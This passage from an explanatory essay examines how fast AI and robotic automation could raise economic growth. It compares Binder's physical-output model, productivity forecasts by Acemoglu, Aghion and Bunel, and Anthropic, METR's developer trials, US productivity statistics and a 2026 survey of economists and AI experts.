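The middle column comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, allowing for maintenance. The right-hand column is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, because robots could change tools and do repairs faster than people, but some downtime is unavoidable.

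Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in a half-built factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy keeps doubling. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a one-year build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With day-and-night operation and no delay on equipment, a two-year wait for every building would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, which still means doubling in 17 months.

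Consumption affects growth the most. In the last row, saving comes from the same kind of formula as Korinek and Suh's, which roughly halves growth in every column. The article's figure, a doubling every 20 months when the economy reinvests half its output, falls between the last two entries of that row.

The bottom-left entry, 36 months, is equivalent to growth of 26% a year. Even with every job automated, Binder's model falls just short of explosive growth if factories keep their present hours and people consume in a fairly ordinary way. Binder thinks both assumptions are too cautious. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second within two years, and he expects governments and companies to notice this advantage.

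### Why the first doubling takes longer

All these rates describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which the US doesn't. To reach that mix, machinery would have to go from 1.1% of US output to 17%, construction from about 5% to about 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%.

Suppose that machines in the toy economy can't switch jobs, and that 20 of the first 100 make steel while 80 assemble. At the starting rate, there is only enough steel to build 20 new machines a year, and all of them should go into steelmaking. The stock of machines takes 2.1 years to double the first time, and then one year to double again.

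Binder simulates this in a simplified model of the whole economy with 71 industries. The electricity industry, one of the slowest to expand, doubles in about four years and again in the next two. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

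Doubling in four years is a growth multiplier of about six. The multiplier reaches ten only during the second doubling, when growth is about 41% a year. A forecast that industry would double every year after full automation is therefore of little use for the first few years, when most of the planning and politics would happen.

### Recipes and robots

Binder holds the recipes in the tables fixed, so a tonne of steel always needs the same inputs it needed in 2017. He calls this conservative because firms designed those methods around human workers at human wages, and a factory without people wouldn't need things like offices or lunches. But growth could also be slower than he estimates. His capital data count buildings and equipment but leave out software and research, which firms also have to pay for. The recipes are also averages for industries at their present size, while machinery would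 have to reach sixteen times its present share of the economy. AI could copy the necessary expertise far faster than people could learn it, so I expect the savings from redesigning production without workers to outweigh these two problems, but nobody has run industry this way.

Binder's most important assumption is that robots can do every job industry needs. He argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also operate a robot, since designing machines and animating figures already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. He cites remote manipulators as evidence that hardware isn't the obstacle. People have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. But those machines mostly did slow, expensive jobs where a person couldn't go, which is far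 from showing that robots could do all of construction and mining cheaply.

Binder argues that if a few tasks remain hard to automate, people freed from the other tasks can do them. With one task in 20 left, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is the same as in models with weak links, and it assumes that the workers can retrain. At one doubling a year, production would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder thinks someone will probably have automated the last tasks by then. If one task in five were left, production would reach the limit in a little over two years.

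The price of robots matters more than the article suggests. Binder writes there that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same increase cuts the annual growth rate with day-and-night operation from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

His central case assumes a $30,000 robot body that works around the clock and replaces four workers, plus about $3,300 of computing equipment per worker. Tesla hopes to sell a humanoid robot for less than $20,000, but the series puts the current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The computing figure relies on Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand, so a tenfold increase in the figure doesn't cover the worst case.

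### Ore, oil and land

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. The series estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first few doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times. These increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 in total, because mining is a small part of the economy. Copper is the main concern. Its average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and if the economy grew to ten times its present size, the grade would approach a level where extraction becomes far more expensive. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

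Oil would run short first. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and according to the series, the rest could not support even a fivefold expansion with present methods. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

If factories run day and night, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.50 at projected 2030 costs. Replacing them with solar panels and four hours of battery storage lowers it to 0.45. The doubling time is then 17 or 18 months before construction delays, which Binder summarises as closer to two years than one. The solar figure may still be too high, because four hours of storage won't keep a factory running through the night, as the calculation assumes.

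The equation doesn't include land. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates in its fourth part that covering all the land on Earth with advanced solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Eight doublings of current energy use would require three quarters of the land. At one doubling a year, land would begin to limit growth within a decade, unless people put panels at sea or found another source of power.

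### How fast better technology could go

That fourth part also drops the assumption of 2017 technology and covers the physical limit on how fast the economy could grow. The limit depends on energy payback time, the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy running on such panels can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, or a tenth per day, even if everything else is free.

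In Binder's tables, today's solar panels have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. That alone caps the growth rate at 0.64 a year, a doubling time of 13 months. But manufacturers make panels to last 25 years, and in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build the next ones.

Binder designed a much lighter system, meant to last one year and using a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, its payback time is about ten days. Adding the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a doubling time of at least 16 days. Doubling times for other designs range from about nine to 23 days.

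This estimate roughly matches the one from fruit flies and rats, but its method is better because it adds up the energy in actual materials. It covers only energy, though. Binder says that robots and chips have longer supply chains, which could set a tighter limit and are harder to analyse. The design also assumes decades of engineering progress, so the estimate describes a possible late stage of an industrial expansion, not its start.

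### Permission and demand

Governments could ban automated industry. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doubts that such bans would hold, because automated factories could go almost anywhere. If one American state banned them, another would collect the profits, and China might allow them even if the United States did not. He expects that "someone would say yes." Still, a country that allows them has to build an industrial base, and growth is slow for the first few years even without opposition.

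He similarly treats slow adoption by businesses as a delay of a few years that matters little when nobody knows whether the AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth ever happens, but those few years matter for a forecast of the 2030s.

Growth would also depend on demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling every 20 months, production would reach ten times its present level in about five and a half years. After that, most of the demand would have to come from things people don't yet buy, or from governments and companies trying to outbuild one another. An arms race could absorb ever more steel, so demand need not stop growth, but growth of that kind would not be prosperity in the usual sense.

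In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026) accepts that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks it shows "very little about its likelihood". The series partly agrees, but argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics".

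### The same future in tonnes and in dollars

Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices needed for the conversion would collapse. Physical output and GDP can grow at very different rates. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the example of an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of brass instead of three, while buying as many apples as before.

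Total spending falls from $6 to $4.50. Real GDP is supposed to remove the effect of price changes, but measured growth depends on which year's prices the statistician uses. Output triples at the old prices and rises 36% at the new ones. American statisticians take the geometric average of the two growth factors, 3 and 1.36, which gives a rise of 102%.

Now suppose that brass does the same thing every year, with output up fivefold and the price down to a tenth.

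| Year | Growth in brass output | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 102% |
| 2 | 400% | 67% |
| 3 | 400% | 41% |
| 4 | 400% | 23% |

After four years, the economy makes 625 times as much brass, and its real GDP is a little under six times as large. GDP growth slows because of Baumol's cost disease. In the fourth year, brass output grows 133 times as fast as a 3% baseline and GDP grows 8 times as fast, so forecasts of a 133-fold and an 8-fold speedup would both be right.

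New goods also make growth harder to measure. Trammell defines growth in real consumption as the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. A new product has almost no share of spending when it first appears, so its fastest growth barely counts, however much it changes people's lives. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said that "real GDP is not a quantity." He argues that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the other way round.

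AI output is already growing faster than GDP shows, because GDP mainly records spending on AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), American AI computing capacity is growing more than 200% a year, faster than spending on it, and the computing needed for a given level of AI falls by about two thirds a year. The post puts the growth of AI output, adjusted for quality, at more than 2,000% a year. The first two rates together would multiply output only about ninefold a year, so the larger figure presumably includes other improvements in quality.

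This also helps explain why people who agree about the technology can still disagree about growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an "intelligence explosion" and much faster scientific progress, but its growth forecasts differ from those of explosive-growth theorists "by orders of magnitude".

How far GDP would lag behind in Binder's scenario depends largely on how much the economy reinvests, because GDP includes spending on new machinery. If people consumed most of the output, cheap goods would shrink as a share of their spending, and measured growth would slow as it does with brass. If a country instead spent nearly everything on factories and weapons, its GDP would grow almost as fast as its steel output, even if its citizens lived no better than before.

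## Measured gains so far and what they add up to

Nobody has yet built the automated factories in Binder's calculations. Economists can also measure how much time today's AI saves on particular tasks and estimate what those savings would add to the whole economy, which gives much smaller numbers. Haskel and Corrado report forecasts ranging from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra growth a year in labour productivity (output per hour of work) over a decade. On a 2% baseline, even the top of that range would multiply growth by less than three.

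### From minutes saved to a growth rate

Most of these forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. According to the theorem, when one activity becomes more productive, economy-wide total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of total output. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

Forecasters apply this to all the tasks that AI affects at once. The online article *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a chain of four numbers:

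$$\text{TFP gain} \approx E \times F \times S \times L$$

*E* is the share of all work, weighted by wages, that AI could do or help with. *F* is the fraction of that work where using AI is worth the cost. *S* is the fraction of labour cost that AI saves on the work where it is worth using. *L* is labour's share of income, which is included because saving a worker's time doesn't save money on buildings or machines.

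Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low forecast this way in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of which job tasks language models could speed up |
| *F*, fraction worth automating | 23% | A cost study of computer vision |
| *S*, labour cost saved | 27% | The average of two experiments, one on writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%) |
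| *L*, labour's share | 53.5% | Industry data |

Multiplying the four numbers gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If TFP would otherwise grow 1.25% a year, that is a multiplier of 1.05. Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he lowered the ten-year figure to about 0.53%.

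In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own estimates of the inputs and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their inputs were 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%. The first three are the exposed share, the fraction worth automating and the saving, which are about three, two and one and a half times as large as Acemoglu's. The gap therefore comes mainly from the share of work handed over to AI, which is 30% on their inputs and 4.6% on Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel expected the falling price of computing to make many more tasks worth automating within the decade. That seems the better assumption, since a cost study of computer vision is weak evidence about chatbots that cost a few cents a task.

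They made a second estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. A repeat of the electricity boom of the 1920s would add 1.3 percentage points a year, and a repeat of the computer boom around 2000 would add 0.8.

Both papers date from 2024 and assume AI stays close to what it could do then. Their evidence on savings came from people using early chatbots to write short pieces or to get help answering customers. Neither forecast covers agents that work alone for hours, which companies now use widely. Both forecasts are best read as estimates of what 2024's AI would add as it spread.

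### Newer versions of the calculation

The 2024 OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, or 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity growth once firms have added machinery to match. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attributed the spread of forecasts, most of which fall between about 0.1 and 1 point, to the choice of model and its assumptions.

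Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) relied on usage data rather than experiments. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations and had its model Claude estimate how long each task would take a person without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude's estimates implied that AI cut the time by about 80%. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, Anthropic then weighted the savings by the share of each job made up of such tasks and by that job's share of the national payroll, and assumed that labour receives 64% of income. The result was an extra 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 1.8 points of labour productivity growth, over ten years.

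| Forecast | Share of all work done with AI | Labour cost saved on it | Labour's share | TFP gain a year | Multiplier on a 1.25% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 54% | 0.07 points | 1.05 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 30% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 points | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 21% | 80% | 64% | 1.1 points | 1.9 |

The formula produces Anthropic's result if the share of work is 21%. *AI Economics* instead attributes the entire gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to the saving per task. But raising that saving from 27% to 80% accounts for only a threefold difference, and the gap is about seventeenfold. No saving per task could close it, because even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of work at no cost, TFP would rise only 0.24 points a year. Most of the remaining gap comes from his assumption that firms will find AI worth using on less than a quarter of the tasks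 it can help with.

Anthropic's estimate of 80% time savings is probably too high for this purpose. Its method compares the estimated time without AI with the length of the conversation, so it misses the time people spend afterwards checking and fixing the answer. People also bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Anthropic checked the estimates against recorded times on software engineering tasks and found them promising, but software is the easiest field to check.

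Hulten's theorem is exact only for small improvements, so it is inexact for a saving as large as 80%. If software, which is 2% of the economy, became free, the theorem would give a gain of 2%. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 0.9% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which means that tasks substitute poorly for one another. When tasks substitute easily, the theorem underestimates the gain.

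Forecasts also depend on which effects of AI they include. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four channels in Acemoglu's paper: AI can take over more tasks, make workers better at the tasks they keep, improve at tasks that machines already do, or create new tasks. Acemoglu's 0.07 points cover only the first two. Jones and Tonetti traced practically all American TFP growth since 1950 to the third, as machines kept improving at tasks they had already taken over. If AI follows that pattern, Acemoglu's low forecast leaves out the main source of growth.

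All three forecasts in the table also treat AI's effect as a level gain and spread it over ten years. The yearly figures would double if adoption took five years and halve if it took twenty.

### Timing software developers

Programming is where people use AI most intensively, so it has the most careful measurements. They don't agree well.

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Although the developers had just spent months timing their own work, they thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

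The trial used tools that are now nearly two years old, and it tested them on projects where the developers needed the least help. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates 6% less time for the whole sample.

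METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also discouraged people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took.

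METR's trial missed the tasks where AI helped most. Anthropic's method has the opposite problem, because it covers only tasks that people chose to give to AI. The true average time saving is presumably between METR's 4–18% and Anthropic's 80%, a very wide range to use in a growth forecast.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. Respondents also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times across three ways of asking the question.

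METR illustrates the difference between speedup and value with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for a dataset. Building it by hand would have taken days, so the speedup is enormous, but the project hardly needs the dashboard and the researcher would not have built it without AI. Growth depends on value, so a forecaster who uses a threefold speedup in Hulten's formula will overestimate the gain.

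The value figures may be too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did probably like AI more than most. METR examined the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Still, there is much better evidence that the gains are growing than there is for their size. The same respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the gains measured in the trials also rose over that period.

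### From more code to more software

Faster coding adds to output only if more software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. Interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and agents that work alone to 180%.

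According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the same developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. New apps appeared faster in the main app stores, but total downloads and reviews didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which fits the low values that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With that elasticity, a 2.8-fold rise in coding and a 1.3-fold rise in releases imply that unlimited coding would raise releases by only about a third if the other steps stayed the same. Since releases have already risen by 30%, better coding tools would add almost nothing until AI also helped with testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

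Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed companies instead of individuals, using data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, mostly because some took longer over security checks and legal approval, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that were still waiting. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%, but the number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

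These gains are smaller than on GitHub partly because a firm-wide average includes engineers who never opened the tool. Developers may also adopt an agent just when they are about to start something big, and matching them with similar developers can't fully correct for that. I trust the company study more as a guide to the economy, but it doesn't show that the tool had no effect. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but they can't rule out a 10% gain, which would be very large for a tool that most firms had used for about a year.

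### What the national statistics show

If AI were already raising growth a lot, the effect should appear first in the United States, where companies have invested the most in it. American labour productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked hardly changed. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

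The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, a speedup of 0.7 points or a multiplier of about 1.5. But growth in 2007–19 was unusually slow, and compared with the average since 1947, about 2.1%, the multiplier is roughly 1. The faster period also began three years before ChatGPT came out, and it includes the pandemic, when low-paid services closed and average output per hour jumped. AI could account for some of the 0.7 points, but we can't tell how much from the total.

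GDP growth looks more dramatic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its first estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of spending on AI infrastructure and software. Growth had been 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025.

Much of this is spending on AI and not output that AI produced. GDP counts a new data centre when a company builds it, whether or not anyone makes money from the computers inside. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimates for the quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. If that equipment makes up 2% of GDP, it contributed about 0.75 points to growth. But the United States imports many of the chips, and statisticians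 subtract imports, so the net contribution was smaller. Data centres also crowded out home building, which shrank by 3.3%. The remaining contribution is hard to estimate, but it would fall to zero as soon as investment levelled off.

Data quality is another problem, because revisions to software prices can noticeably change measured growth. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision largely to new figures for software prices. The revision raised the level of GDP by about 0.2%, as much as AI would add in three years on Acemoglu's forecast.

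Economists have tried to estimate AI's contribution to growth from investment. In growth accounting, each kind of capital contributes its growth rate times its share of income, so a forecaster can project AI's contribution from spending on software, data and reorganisation. Using this method, Jonathan Haskel estimates that contribution at up to 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract of a 2026 talk published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. This is a long-run projection, not a measurement of AI's gains so far. Anthropic's forecast would put American productivity growth at between 3.3% and 4% a year, depending on the baseline, and growth has clearly not reached that rate yet.

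### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to look for early signs of something much larger. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what the data should look like if growth were heading for a point after which it accelerates without limit. The answer depends on whether computing substitutes easily for other goods and for labour. If it does, several trends should appear together:

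- People spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- The stock of capital grows faster than output.
- Information technology makes up more and more of that stock.
- Productivity growth speeds up.

Most of these trends did not appear in Nordhaus's American data. The few that did, such as capital's rising share of income, moved so slowly that a singularity would be around a century away. Trammell and Korinek's checks, updated to 2025, gave similar results.

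A rough, partial rerun with figures for late 2026 looks a little more favourable to Nordhaus's hypothesis. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Investment in computers is growing about three times as fast as business investment overall. Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s.

I don't think these are strong signals. Labour's share has been falling since about 2000, well before AI could replace many workers, and it also falls when profits are high for other reasons. Fast-growing investment in computers doesn't mean that computers are taking over the capital stock, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Productivity growth has recovered to its postwar average and would have to rise well above it to pass the test. Nordhaus's tests also extrapolate from trends, so they would miss a change that began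 only when AI could do nearly all tasks.

### Why the gains may come late

A technology can be useful for years before productivity statistics improve, and the statistics can get worse first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain staff, redesign processes and organise data. Statisticians count the hours that go into this work but mostly don't count its results as output.

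Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For a year, five of them redesign the firm around AI and the rest produce 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started. The statistics understate progress while firms are reorganising and overstate it later.

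The J-curve makes weak statistics compatible with a later speedup, but it can't show that one is coming, because a technology that never produced gains would also start with a dip. Evidence that firms are reorganising supports the theory in this case, and Chen and Stratton's finding that code reviewers are overloaded is at least a sign that many firms haven't finished.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for slow adoption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In software, for example, a test can show that code runs, but someone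 still has to decide whether a company should ship it.

The strength of their argument depends on why organisations are slow. If the delay comes mostly from habit and training, it should shrink over a decade or so, much as manufacturers eventually rearranged their factories around electric motors. If human review is a weak link, the delay could last until AI can do the reviewing, and then end quite suddenly. The 30% rise in releases that Demirer and co-authors found fits both explanations, as does nearly everything else economists have measured so far. New firms that start without human reviewers could avoid the delay, and studies of existing companies would miss them.

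Ordinary year-to-year swings in TFP growth, like the one between 2021 and 2022, make the national statistics even less informative. If TFP growth typically strays 1.5 points from its average in any one year, an economist would need about seven years of data to distinguish Anthropic's extra 1.1 points from chance, about 20 years for Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, and around two thousand years for Acemoglu's 0.07. A rise in TFP growth to 10% a year, which is less than MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade requires, would stand out in the first annual release.

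## What experts and financial markets expect

Researchers can't yet use national statistics to distinguish between most of these forecasts, so some have studied expectations instead. One team asked economists, AI specialists and proven forecasters how fast they expect the US economy to grow through 2050. Others have tried to infer investors' expectations from interest rates.

### The 2026 survey

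For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, mostly from think tanks. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The questions took eight hours to answer on average.

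Everyone forecast growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, once based on all their beliefs about AI and again under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
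- In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

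The median forecast, taking everything into account, was growth of 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts by governments and private firms are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the growth multiplier is about 1.25 or 1.5, respectively. But the US economy grew 2.4% a year in 2021–25, and relative to that there is almost no speedup.

The groups differ more about 2045–49, especially if AI progress is rapid. The chances of moderate or rapid progress in this table come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

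| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress | Typical 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

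The highest and lowest group medians after rapid progress differ by 1.8 points, while a typical economist's own range spans six points.

### Why 3.5% and not 30%

The economists' 3.5% growth forecast looks low for a world in which machines beat people at most tasks. The scenario also includes AI that finishes years of research in days, yet they expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow 2.5% a year, a fifth of the rate needed to fit a century of productivity growth into a decade.

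Their other forecasts help explain this. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now, and unemployment to be only 6%. In this forecast, people still do much of the work two decades after machines could have done most of it. Weak links like those in Jones and Tonetti's simulations would then still limit growth.

The scenario's wording also allows for this. An AI that costs as much as the person it replaces meets the standard, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a machine worker that barely covers its own cost adds almost nothing to growth. The scenarios don't specify whether machines become much cheaper than the people they replace.

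In their written explanations, economists most often argued that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That argument is weak by itself, because growth has reached unprecedented rates before.

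### Agreeing about AI, disagreeing about growth

A common explanation for the gap between forecasts is that people disagree about how good AI will get. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the gap largely to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists don't. Cunningham wrote in a 2025 essay, which Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

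The survey can separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects, because it has everyone forecast growth under the same AI scenarios. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. If they instead both put the chance at 10%, but one expects 4% growth under rapid progress and the other 14%, their overall forecasts are still 2.2% and 3.2%. In that case they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

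Karger and colleagues separated the two across the whole group of economists. Each economist gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth, both overall and if progress is rapid. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers and inferred what the economist expected if progress isn't rapid. They then pooled the curves and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. These are the results for growth in 2025–29.

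| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about whether AI progress will be rapid | 0.3% |

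Disagreement about how AI affects growth contributes about 50 times as much to the spread in forecasts as disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid. The figures for 2045–49 are similar.

Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A 13-point difference in the probability then changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than three and a half points.

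The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, although economists disagreed most about which of the two was more likely. It therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small, because economists expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, a gap that would shift only one or two percentage points of the total variance. Karger and colleagues also note that two people who both imagine rapid progress may picture AI with different capabilities. They think most respondents pictured something similar, with AI advancing faster at thinking than at physical work.

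Many low published forecasts, such as Acemoglu's, assume AI close to that of 2024, so Cunningham could be right about the wider debate. But that explanation may not apply to these economists, because most of them don't forecast explosive growth even when they assume much better AI, so assuming better AI wouldn't be enough to end the disagreement.

In a related survey by the same institute in February 2026, respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

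### People in and around AI companies

None of the groups forecasts growth near Aschenbrenner's 30% a year by the end of the decade. Even assuming rapid progress, the AI experts forecast 3.7% for 2025–29, and their typical 90th percentile was 6.5%. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the AI experts' forecast for the rapid scenario is 8% in 2050.

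One reason may be who answered the survey. About 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and nearly half of the "AI experts" work in policy, not at AI companies. The rapid scenario may also involve less AI progress than Aschenbrenner expects, because he thinks AI will keep improving itself far beyond human ability. The survey's web page also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them.

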